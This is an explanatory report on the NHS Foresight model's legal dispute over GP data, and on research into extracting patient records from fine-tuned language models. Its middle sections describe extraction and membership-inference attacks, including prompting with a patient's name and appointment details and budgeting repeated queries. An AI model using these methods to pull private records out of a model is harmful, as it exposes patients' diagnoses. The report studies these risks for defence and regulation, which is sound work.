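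Part of the training data came from GPs, England's family doctors. In 2020 the government directed NHS England's predecessor to collect coded GP records for Covid-19 purposes, and practices had to supply them by law. The researchers got access through COVID-IMPACT-UK, a research programme on Covid-19 and other health conditions. The programme's applicant was the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). NHS England's *AGD minutes 12th June 2025* (2025) list sixteen universities as the programme's data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process the data.

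Neither of the two main opt-outs kept a patient out of Foresight altogether. With a *Type 1* opt-out, a patient tells her GP practice not to share her record for purposes beyond her care. It takes effect before NHS England collects any data, so these patients' GP records never reached the model. But ZME Science reported that this opt-out did not cover hospital and other data. The *national data opt-out* is meant to stop the use of confidential information for research and planning across the health service. NHS England's *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice* lists exceptions to it, including legal requirements and an overriding public interest. NHS England did not apply it to pandemic work.

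A patient who had registered only the national opt-out could therefore have had both her hospital admissions and her GP history used in training, because of the exception for pandemic work. Whether Foresight was really a Covid-19 project thus determined both whether it complied with the purpose rule and whether NHS England had been entitled to override her refusal.

### The case for the project

The researchers argued that a model meant to serve everyone must be trained on everyone's data. Chris Tomlinson, one of the leaders at UCL, said in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases, and that national data can represent them. This is a serious argument against asking for consent, because if people with a rare disease or from a small minority refused more often than others, the model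 could work worst for them.

NHS England stressed its control over the data. Only approved researchers could work with the de-identified records, and both the records and the trained model stayed in the secure environment. Members of the public had helped approve the project. King's College London likewise said the data and the model remained under strict NHS control.

The project's supporters also maintained that it was Covid-19 research. Critics at the campaign group medConfidential later claimed that the original publicity barely mentioned this limit, but Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), dated 8 May, the week of the launch, includes it among its main points. NHS England's case study lists moving "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim, which implies that the team saw itself as working within the limit at the time.

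### The doctors' objection and the pause

GPs are data controllers, accountable for what happens to their patients' records. A joint technology committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that the Covid-19 data were being used to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the BMA said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. In a statement of 4 June, the RCGP (2025) said patients had to be able to trust that nobody would use their data in ways they had not permitted.

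Most patients had given no permission, because the government had ordered the collection. The doctors were defending a limit on that order, under which practices had handed over the records for Covid-19 purposes only.

NHS England agreed to the pause and asked its data protection officer to review the data sharing. NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025), from its independent Advisory Group for Data, record the decision and note that researchers could start no new projects under the COVID-IMPACT-UK agreement, and that the last projects awaiting approval would go to the advisory group.

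### The complaint to the regulator

medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (6 July 2025) set out a detailed case for the ICO, which was already looking into a complaint from the BMA. Much of the case concerned who had approved Foresight. NHS England had said that its advisory group reviewed projects and that a panel including the BMA and the RCGP also reviewed any that used GP data. The panel had discussed the parent programme in 2020 and 2021, but Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no mention of it in either body's minutes. A board within HDR UK's programme had approved it instead.

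The group also disputed a government minister's description of the data as anonymous. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers, but left the rest of each record intact and linked. medConfidential gave the example of a woman who has given birth three or more times. The dates of those births are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who knows them could find her record and read every other diagnosis in it. This is a strong argument that the records were personal data, at least for NHS England, and that the purpose rule therefore applied. It does not show that anyone identified a patient, and the controls on the secure environment made that less likely.

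medConfidential argued that a 2020 approval for Covid-19 research could not cover a general-purpose medical model from 2023. The launch publicity gave this argument some support, since it described predicting heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses. The researchers replied that they were predicting direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19. But the pandemic delayed treatment for nearly every disease, so a purpose that includes all its indirect effects excludes very little.

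If Foresight went beyond Covid-19, it broke the limits set by the government's direction, the data sharing agreement and the GPs' duty of confidentiality. The GDPR's research rule would treat even research unrelated to Covid-19 as compatible with the original purpose, but it does not widen the direction or the agreement, or lift the duty of confidentiality.

### What the reviews found

Little about the reviews is public. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record an update on Foresight in a confidential session but give no result. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it.

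The fullest account of the outcome is *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, one of the complainants. According to the group, the ICO accepted that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint against the charity. The ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that it was a Covid-19 project. medConfidential objects that NHS England had relied on HDR UK's assurances. If this account is right, the ICO faulted how the project got its approval but largely accepted the researchers' description of its purpose.

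The other COVID-IMPACT-UK projects offer some evidence of how well the programme had checked purposes. medConfidential reports that when the advisory group reviewed the projects awaiting approval in June 2025, it did not support most of them. Eight later went forward after revision. The group advised NHS England to ensure that future changes to them stayed within the Covid-19 direction, and advised the data controller to check that each application was open about any plan to create models. Foresight never went through this review, so these findings do not prove that it would have failed.

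In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint on the model, now called Foresight-E. In passages quoted by medConfidential, they write that before the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full training set, and had run initial evaluations of its predictions. They had not yet asked to export any results. No results had therefore been cleared for outsiders to examine when supporters spoke at the launch of finding high-risk patients and reducing inequalities. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) treats this as proof that the claims had no basis. That conclusion is too strong, because the team had internal results, but the lack of cleared results does weaken the argument that proven benefits justified using the data.

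medConfidential also points to a line in the preprint that tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK first. It takes this as evidence that the charity was a data controller after all. A contact address is weak evidence of that, because an organisation can handle requests without deciding them. The charity's role in approving projects is better evidence.

The project was still on hold in late 2026. As far as is publicly known, the trained weights remain in the secure environment, which is why the Covid-19 limit can still be enforced in practice. The model learned from 40,000 types of event and could have many uses, but nobody can use it without NHS England's agreement. If the team had taken a copy elsewhere, the limit would have depended on contracts and on whether the weights still counted as personal data.

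### A new purpose by government order

In February 2026 the health secretary widened the permitted uses of the GP data. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that the data could previously be shared only for Covid-19 research, and that NHS England must now also share them for wider research in approved studies. Participants must have given explicit consent, or someone must have given it for them, with separate arrangements for adults who cannot decide for themselves. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes the change as a new purpose for existing data, while medConfidential says the government broke a promise.

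Both descriptions are fair, but the new order does not authorise a whole-population model like Foresight, because almost none of the 57 million people had agreed to share their GP records with a study they had joined. A study of volunteers could use the order to train a model if its consent form covered that. Under NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* (2026), a Type 1 opt-out still takes priority over consent to a study. Someone who opted out years ago and then volunteered for research might not realise that her GP record is missing from the study.

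### Australia's I-MED inquiry

An Australian case from the same summer depended on whether patients could be identified from their data, rather than on the purpose it was used for. I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, gave patients' scans and reports to Annalise.ai without asking the patients. Annalise.ai, I-MED's joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, used them to train software that reads scans. After the news site *Crikey* reported this in 2024, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner made preliminary inquiries and found that I-MED had shared just under 30 million patient studies, each covering one imaging session, between 2020 and 2022.

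Australian law generally allows a company to use health information for a second purpose without consent only if patients would reasonably expect it and it relates directly to the first. Training a commercial product might well have failed that test. The regulator didn't have to apply it because it decided that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they were no longer personal information. I-MED had searched the records for identifying text, blacked out text at the edges of images, scrambled identification numbers and shifted dates. Its contract also banned Annalise.ai from trying to identify patients. The process had missed personal details in a very small number of cases, but the regulator closed its inquiries in 2025 without taking action.

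I-MED shifted the dates in its data, whereas Foresight had to be trained on an accurate sequence of events, which can identify a person. I-MED also sent its data to an outside company, while Foresight's never left NHS control. Patients might reasonably mind I-MED's arrangement more, yet the purpose rule applied only to Foresight's.

A British hospital could try I-MED's approach on its discharge letters. Under ICO guidance, anonymising personal data counts as processing, so the hospital would need a legal ground to do this, which it could usually find. If the letters then became truly anonymous, neither the GDPR nor the duty of confidentiality would require the hospital to keep to a "diabetes research only" limit.

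## What fine-tuned models retain about individual patients

Researchers can test whether a model fine-tuned on medical records reveals anything about an individual patient. The result may determine whether HIPAA or the GDPR applies to the weights. Several groups have trained models on medical records and tried to extract the records. Some recovered almost nothing, but in one study, a model given a patient's appointment details usually repeated passages from several of that patient's notes.

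### How researchers measure retention

In the most common test, extraction from a prefix, the tester gives the model the opening (prefix) of a training letter and checks whether the model continues with the exact words that followed. Testers usually require a match of at least 30 or 50 tokens, since shorter matches can arise by chance. Many also use *greedy decoding*, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable but can miss text that a real user would obtain.

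*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a general-purpose model with 12 billion weights. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reproduced 36 tokens of a training passage correctly. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so the output departed from the passage there and did not return to it. When the software instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need about six tries on average.

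If one query produces a passage with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each query has a probability $p = 0.001$ of producing a passage from the woman's letter. Someone who sends 1,000 queries has a $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$ chance of seeing the passage at least once. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 queries. A tester can instead calculate $p$ directly by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token, given the tokens before it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out the same calculation.

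An attacker also has to recognise the true passage among the false ones. As Hayes and colleagues point out, people can often check a telephone or credit card number by other means. A diagnosis is usually harder to check.

*Membership inference* tests only whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be revealing if, say, every letter in the set came from an HIV clinic. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on fine-tuned models, compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models assign to a text. If fine-tuning has made the text much more probable, it was probably in the training set. Researchers often score such tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

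*Counterfactual memorization* comes closest to measuring a record's influence. It is the model's expected performance on a record when the record is in training, minus its expected performance when it is not. In the notation that Savine quotes from earlier work,

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)]$$

where $x$ is the record, $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the data with and without it, $A$ is the training procedure and $M$ measures how well the resulting model predicts $x$.

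For example, the hospital could train 200 models, each on a random half of its 40,000 letters. About 100 of the models would be trained on the woman's letter. If those models gave the name of her rare disorder an average probability of 4% at the right place in the letter, and the others gave it 0.5%, the counterfactual memorization of that name would be 3.5 percentage points. For a standard sentence that ends every letter, both groups might average 98%, so the difference would be zero, although an extraction test could count the sentence as memorized.

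Training 200 models is expensive, and none of the medical studies below did it. The best of them uses a cheaper substitute, comparing patients whose records were in the training set with similar patients whose records were not.

### What an attacker has to know

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes still contained names. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, because the researchers wanted to study the people a leak would harm most.

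They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. For each diagnosis, they tested 200 patients from the training set and 200 from outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the condition. AUC here measures how well the output separated patients with the condition from those without it.

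| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in training | Gain over patients not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor, practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

A billing clerk, or a relative who sees an appointment reminder, would know the details in the last row. With those details, the AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. At least one passage of 30 or more tokens from the patient's own notes appeared in 95.9% of the outputs, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. An attacker who knew about one visit could therefore obtain text about other visits.

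The AUCs count only outputs that mentioned the condition, which for HIV was about a third of outputs, averaged over all types of prompt. When an output attributed an abortion to a patient in the training set, it was right 98% of the time, but about half the patients tested had had one. If only 7.7% had, as in the full training set, the same error rates would make such an output right about 80% of the time, which would still be a serious disclosure.

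An attacker who knows a patient's name may be able to recover other details from a fine-tuned model. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They took medical questions and answers from Reddit and added invented patients, with names, birth dates, cities and email addresses. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result and tried to recover each patient's details. For cities and birth dates, their attack ranks possible answers by how much the patient's name raises their probability compared with a prompt that names nobody. Without this correction, large cities would tend to rank highest for every patient.

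An attack counted as successful if the right answer was among its 50 best guesses. Given only a patient's name, it found the right city for 15.7% of patients, compared with 11.1% using the model before fine-tuning. For email addresses, the figures were 15.9% and 7.9%. The model could guess some addresses before fine-tuning because many contain the owner's name. The attack found the right birth date for only 0.2% of patients.

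An attacker who also knew what the training records generally looked like did much better on cities, scoring 22.3% after fine-tuning compared with 7.6% before. This was almost as good as having the patient's own record with the personal details blacked out. This is a risk for the hospital because anyone who has received one of its discharge letters knows the format.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the opposite attack, in which someone has part of an anonymised record and wants the name. Their material closely resembles the hospital's: 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich. They used these to train small adapters for several models to write follow-up plans. They then prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a patient's or other person's name and checked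 whether the name came next.

With greedy decoding, the smallest Llama model tested, which has a billion weights, produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the model was given the first letter of each name, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but both totals covered only 15 different names. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave an average of 46, with large variation between runs. On a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, the same model produced no correct names with greedy decoding.

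Recovering a name from a record may simply be harder than recovering a record from a name. But Szep and colleagues also used a much smaller model than Ronaghi's group did, and trained it in a way that did less to make it learn names.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model closer to Foresight, the English model that predicts coded medical events. EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified American hospital records. The researchers counted a condition as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the histories the model generated. Given only a patient's age, the model never predicted an infectious disease, substance abuse or a mental health condition. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it predicted a mental health condition 202 times and was right in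 72% of those cases.

An attacker who already has 50 codes from someone's medical record knows a great deal about them. The result also doesn't prove memorization, because a good model should be able to predict some diagnoses from a patient's history. It suggests that the risk is low from strangers who know only someone's age. But it is weak evidence about Foresight itself, which was trained on data from far more people and which nobody outside the NHS environment can test.

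### Boilerplate, guesses and private details

A model can repeat much of the text in medical records without revealing anything about a patient, because doctors paste in standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". In the tests by Ronaghi and colleagues with appointment details, 36% of the memorized tokens came from such templates. The share was about 87.5% in the section of the notes that lists symptoms by body system. Of the memorized passages, 45% appeared word for word in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. That leaves a good deal of private text, particularly in the sections on medical history.

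In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 records of patients admitted through the emergency departments of the Yale New Haven hospitals. They then gave the model the opening of each record and let it continue. The 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 pieces of what they call protected health information, each of which they confirmed against the patient's record.

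The 3,192 items consist of 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The software that found them also counts the names of hospitals and clinicians and patients' professions, which are not among HIPAA's 18 identifiers. The study's example of a name is a doctor who signed a report, and its breakdown does not separate doctors from patients. It also combines dates with ages, although HIPAA's list includes only ages of 90 and above. The main results give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, which could have produced some correct ages by chance. The total is therefore not a count of identified patients, and the published breakdown does not show how many patients the model exposed.

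The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 items that the software had missed. They take this as a sign that automatic de-identification may not be enough. But 23 of the 30 were mentions of a patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers. The researchers found 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of substance use or similar histories and 34 of family members. These are better evidence, because a hospital could leave nearly all such details in a letter properly de-identified under HIPAA.

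In other respects, the count may be too low, because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding with one output per record and did not attempt a targeted attack. The formula for repeated queries implies that a persistent attacker would find more.

Their measurements of exact copying do include the untuned model, and they show why this baseline is needed. Given the first 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 28.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% for the untuned model. The untuned model had presumably never seen these private records, so its matches must come from stock phrases or text already in the prompt. With a 50-token prompt, the figures were 2.3% for the fine-tuned model and zero for the untuned one.

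A model can also reveal a true diagnosis by inferring it. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Their model predicted HIV in more than 30% of the histories it generated for this patient. Low counts are common in people with HIV, so a doctor might suspect the same. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated for that patient, although nothing obvious in the prompt pointed to it.

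To check whether a model has memorized a patient or is using a general pattern, the paper changes a personal detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age, and runs it again. If a prediction disappears when the age changes from 48 to 49, the model has probably memorized one person. If the prediction holds for patients of similar ages, as it did in the two cases the paper presents in detail, the model is more likely using a general pattern. This test is easy to run, but it is weaker than comparing patients inside and outside the training set, because a memorized diagnosis might survive a small change to the prompt.

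### What makes a model retain more

Repetition is the best-known cause of memorization. Text recurs in patients' records because doctors copy it from one note into the next. Among the memorized passages that Ronaghi and colleagues classed as both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. A person with a long illness and many admissions may therefore be more exposed than someone treated once for a broken wrist.

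In the Munich discharge summaries, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack extracted it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when Szep and colleagues trained it with steps about ten times as large. They suspect that the text around a name and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than how often it appears.

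Extra passes through the data increase copying, much as repetition does. Li and colleagues saved a medical version of Llama 3 after each pass through the Yale records. Copying rose substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving. Its diagnoses were most accurate after the seventh pass, when it reproduced 30-token passages from 7.5% of records. By the tenth pass, this had risen to 11.6% and accuracy had fallen. A hospital that stops training when its model performs best will avoid the worst copying, but copying will already have risen substantially.

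How much a model retains about patients also depends on which text it is trained to produce. When developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers, they usually calculate the loss only on the answers. Furukawa and Oprea deliberately put personal details into the answers, so training directly made the model more likely to produce them. In the Munich study, names appeared only in the text the model read, not in the follow-up plans it learned to write. The letter-drafting model is riskier because its loss covers every token of every letter, including the names.

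Rare conditions probably raise the risk too, because few other letters mention the woman's inherited disorder, so hers has more influence on what the model predicts after the disorder's name. In tests by Ronaghi and colleagues, the model did worst on depression and anxiety, the most common of the six diagnoses, and best on abortion and HIV, which were much less common. The direct evidence is weaker. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with diagnoses and procedures that appeared only once in training. They found two worrying results, involving dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, but could not say whether these came from memorization. They recommend separate checks for patients with such rare diagnoses or procedures and for people over 85, who are easier to identify because the data include so few of them.

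Larger models generally retain more. In the study with invented patients, fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights raised the share of email addresses that the attack found within five guesses by 13.8 percentage points. The increase was 4.8 points for a model with 7 billion weights, and the share fell slightly for one with 3 billion. But larger models also guess correctly more often. The largest model in the Munich study, with 12 billion weights, produced 51 correct names before fine-tuning on discharge summaries and 40 afterwards, so someone who tested only the fine-tuned version could have mistaken all 40 for leaks.

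How much a model retains also depends on which weights the hospital trains. Language models contain *attention* layers, in which query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, and value and output matrices determine what information the layer passes on. Savine trained small adapters for Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on about 3,000 sentences from published reports of drug side effects. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.80 with an adapter on the value matrices, but only 0.68 with one of the same size on the query or key matrices. Larger adapters retained more, up to a point. Hospitals can't easily use this result to protect patients, because earlier research found that tuning the value and output matrices also tends to give the best performance.

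Later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues took a model already trained on clinical guidelines and fine-tuned it on medical exam questions. Of all the guideline passages the model reproduced before or after this fine-tuning, it reproduced up to 87% both times. These passages contained no patient data, but if the hospital's base model had learned from another hospital's notes, fine-tuning it on new letters might leave much of that material in place.

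### Why failed extraction does not rule out influence

Suppose the model gives a sentence from the woman's letter a probability of one in a billion before training and one in a million afterwards. Training on her letter and the others has made the sentence a thousand times more probable, yet an extraction test that sent 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

In a Munich study, Szep and colleagues used greedy decoding to extract names from the smallest Llama model and recovered one name both before and after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model gave the correct names much higher probabilities. Part of the increase may come from learning where names usually appear in the training letters. Even so, fine-tuning had clearly changed what the model computed about these names, and the extraction count did not show this.

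Exact matching also misses information that a model paraphrases. If the woman's letter says that she "was started on metformin for type 2 diabetes" and the model writes that she "takes tablets for her diabetes", a test for 30 identical tokens finds no leak. For this reason, Ronaghi and colleagues scored disclosed diagnoses separately from copied text. When they added the opening sections of a patient's latest note to the appointment details, the model copied more text, but its average performance on the six diagnoses did not improve.

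Li and colleagues also tested a medical version of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned on a set of exam questions. It matched 30 consecutive tokens in 4.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary Llama 3. But when they removed one of a question's possible answers and asked for a replacement, the medical version supplied the exact missing answer 15% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary one.

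Membership inference can also detect nothing. Tonekaboni and colleagues applied it to 10,000 records and found no statistically significant difference between those in the training set and those outside it. The test could still easily identify a few patients without this showing in the average, so they recommend looking at individuals too.

Fine-tuning on the 10,000 Yale records raised the share of cases in which Llama 3's first diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. This gain is the clearest evidence that the patients' records influenced the model, whether or not anyone could extract their text from it.

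### Which of the hospital's patients are exposed

Patients are most exposed when many of their letters repeat the same details and someone in their lives knows when they were in hospital. A former partner who remembers the dates of an admission is a more realistic threat than a stranger. A patient with one routine letter about a common condition is at much lower risk, particularly from someone who knows only her name.

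The woman falls somewhere in between. She has one letter among 40,000, and the hospital trains its model on it once. Patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each, and the model was trained on every note three times. But her letter mentions a very rare disorder, and her sister's letter may mention it too. Her risk would rise if the hospital trained for several passes to get a better model.

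Replacing names with codes before training would remove the attacker's easiest starting point, but not every clue. When Furukawa and Oprea ran a widely used program to strip personal details from their data, it missed nearly half the mentions of locations. A neighbour might still start from the woman's disorder and village. Ronaghi and colleagues say their results may overstate the risk for models trained on de-identified notes, but they have not yet tested any.

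How much patient information leaks also depends on how people access the model. If the hospital's own doctors use it only to draft letters, the hospital can log their queries and limit how many they send. With a limit of 100, a passage that appears once in 1,000 tries has about a 10% chance of coming out. Someone who has downloaded the weights can send unlimited queries and read the model's probabilities directly. Keeping the weights private reduces leakage but does not prevent it. Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could access only through Google's servers. Given only a patient's name, they found the right city in 8.1% of cases, compared with 2.9% before fine-tuning.

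The percentages in these studies cannot be applied to another hospital's model, because they depend on the records, the number of training passes and the model family. Fine-tuning on the same data added much less leakage to a DeepSeek model than to Qwen or Llama models of similar size. Ronaghi and colleagues describe their findings as evidence that serious leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. In other models too, risk probably grows with repetition and with what the attacker knows. The defences that Szep and colleagues tried, including differential privacy, reduced leakage in some settings but did not reliably eliminate it.

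The hospital would have to test its own model. It could keep a few hundred randomly chosen letters out of training, attack the finished model using details a relative or clerk would know, and compare the results for patients inside and outside the training set. If the attack did equally well on both groups, its correct answers would probably be guesses. The hospital has to set those letters aside before training, because once the model has trained on all 40,000, no comparable group is left.

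## Whether model weights count as personal data or as copies

In Europe, the results of a hospital's tests on its own model also help determine whether data protection law applies to the weights at all. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the weights are personal data, even storing them is processing, and the hospital needs a legal ground, a compatible purpose and an exception for health data. If they are anonymous, it needs none of these, and the GDPR does not enforce the woman's "diabetes research only" condition against the finished model.

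Regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether model weights count as personal data. In copyright cases, courts in Munich and London have ruled on whether weights can contain a copy of a song or a photograph.

### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) gave the most sweeping answer in July 2024. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) begins with tokens, the pieces into which software splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone and all of which occur in other words. Training makes "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The commissioner regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about Mia Müller.

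The commissioner then compares weights with things the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. These all point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Tokens and the learned relations between them do not, so in the commissioner's view they don't "relate to" anyone, no matter how well an attacker can extract text.

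Fine-tuned models sometimes repeat their training data, but the commissioner argues that a match can be a coincidence, and that the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks may meet neither condition, because they require expertise and money, the attacker needs the training data to check the results, and bypassing a developer's safeguards could be a crime in Germany.

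On this view, storing the fine-tuned model on a server would have no data protection consequences for the hospital, though it would still need a legal ground for the training. The woman could still ask the hospital to show her, correct or erase what staff type into the system about her and what the system outputs, but she would have no rights over the weights.

The argument about tokens would also mean that written text and patient databases can't contain personal data, because single letters and binary digits don't refer to anyone either. The information about a person lies in how they are arranged. The argument about effort is better, but it suits a chatbot trained on much of the web more than a model fine-tuned on 40,000 discharge letters. When Ronaghi and colleagues gave their model a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details, it nearly always repeated a passage from that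 patient's notes. A hospital can also check an output against its own letters lawfully and at almost no cost.

The commissioner cites the Danish regulator's comparison of a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data merely because it was compiled from personal data. The comparison fits most of what the hospital's model learns, such as the usual order of a letter's sections, but not a passage the model has memorized about one patient.

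Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) later announced a consultation on AI models that started from a different premise, saying that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

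The Irish regulator, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board answered in December that such a model is not always anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and information can relate to a person even if it takes software to read it. This contradicts Hamburg's reasoning about tokens.

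Some models can never be anonymous, because their developers built them to give out information about people in the training data. The board's examples include a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice. A hospital chatbot that answered questions about named patients using information stored in its weights would also fall into this category. The letter-drafting model was not built for that purpose, so whether it is anonymous depends on the evidence.

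For such a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the weights must be insignificant. The likelihood that queries would return such data, whether or not the user was looking for it, must also be insignificant. The hospital has to consider all the means that it or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include how unusual the records are, what other information an attacker could get, the time and money needed, and the state of the technology.

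The likelihood must be insignificant for *any* person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. If an attack recovers identifying text from one letter in 10,000, the average risk looks tiny, but four of the hospital's 40,000 letters leak, and the likelihood is not insignificant for those four patients. The risk to a single patient with a very rare disorder could therefore determine whether the whole model counts as personal data.

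Testing can more easily show that a model leaks data than that it doesn't. If the hospital attacks 300 randomly chosen letters and recovers nothing, the true leakage rate could still be 1%, or 400 letters across the training set. At that rate, the chance of finding no leak would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The EDPB adds that resisting a known attack is evidence only about that attack, so it wants regulators to examine the design too, including what the developer removed from the data, whether training used differential privacy (which limits mathematically how much one record can change the result) and how large the model is compared with its training set. If the hospital can't document all this, a regulator may find that it has broken its duty of accountability, even if no letter has ever leaked.

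The testing required depends on who can access the model. A regulator may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. Filters on outputs reduce the risk from queries, but they don't help once someone has copied the weights.

The EDPB's opinion does not analyse two subjects that matter to hospitals, the ban on processing health data and the compatibility of purposes, though it notes that both may apply. So if a hospital finds that its weights are personal data, it must still work out from the GDPR itself whether it may use them for a new purpose.

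The test also covers only what someone can recover from the model, not how much a record influenced the model or what the owner does with it. Strong privacy protection in training could therefore weaken patients' control over how the model is used. For example, if psychiatric patients gave recordings for depression research and an anonymous model trained on those recordings was sold to an insurer, the patients would have no grounds under the GDPR to object to the sale, at least as far as the weights are concerned.

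National regulators must take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion when they investigate a model, but they decide each case themselves. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that regulators do not always agree on general principles of anonymisation. Regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about a hospital in Hamburg and one in Lyon that hold identical model files.

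### How the French and British regulators apply it

CNIL, the French data protection authority, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. It published the guidance in July 2025, as Bouguettaya reports in *France*. In the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), CNIL tells developers to look first for signs that a model may have memorized personal data and then, in most cases, to attack the model with increasingly difficult methods.

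The letter-drafting model would show nearly every sign on CNIL's list. Its training data are precise and identify people, some of the patients are unusual, and phrases recur from letter to letter. The model writes text that resembles its training text, and it has many weights relative to the amount of data. If the letters average 500 tokens, they contain 20 million tokens, and a model with 8 billion weights has 400 weights per token. CNIL sets no fixed limit for this ratio, but it treats fine-tuning on personal data as a warning sign in itself.

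In one of CNIL's examples, which is almost the same as this report's, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on pseudonymised medical reports to help write new ones. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text used to train the base model, but not from the reports. The hospital may stop testing there and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it may try stronger attacks to find out how exposed they are, which could justify lighter safeguards. The model is not anonymous in either case. A hospital can therefore come under the GDPR because of the data the base model's developer trained it on, even if none of the hospital's own records leak.

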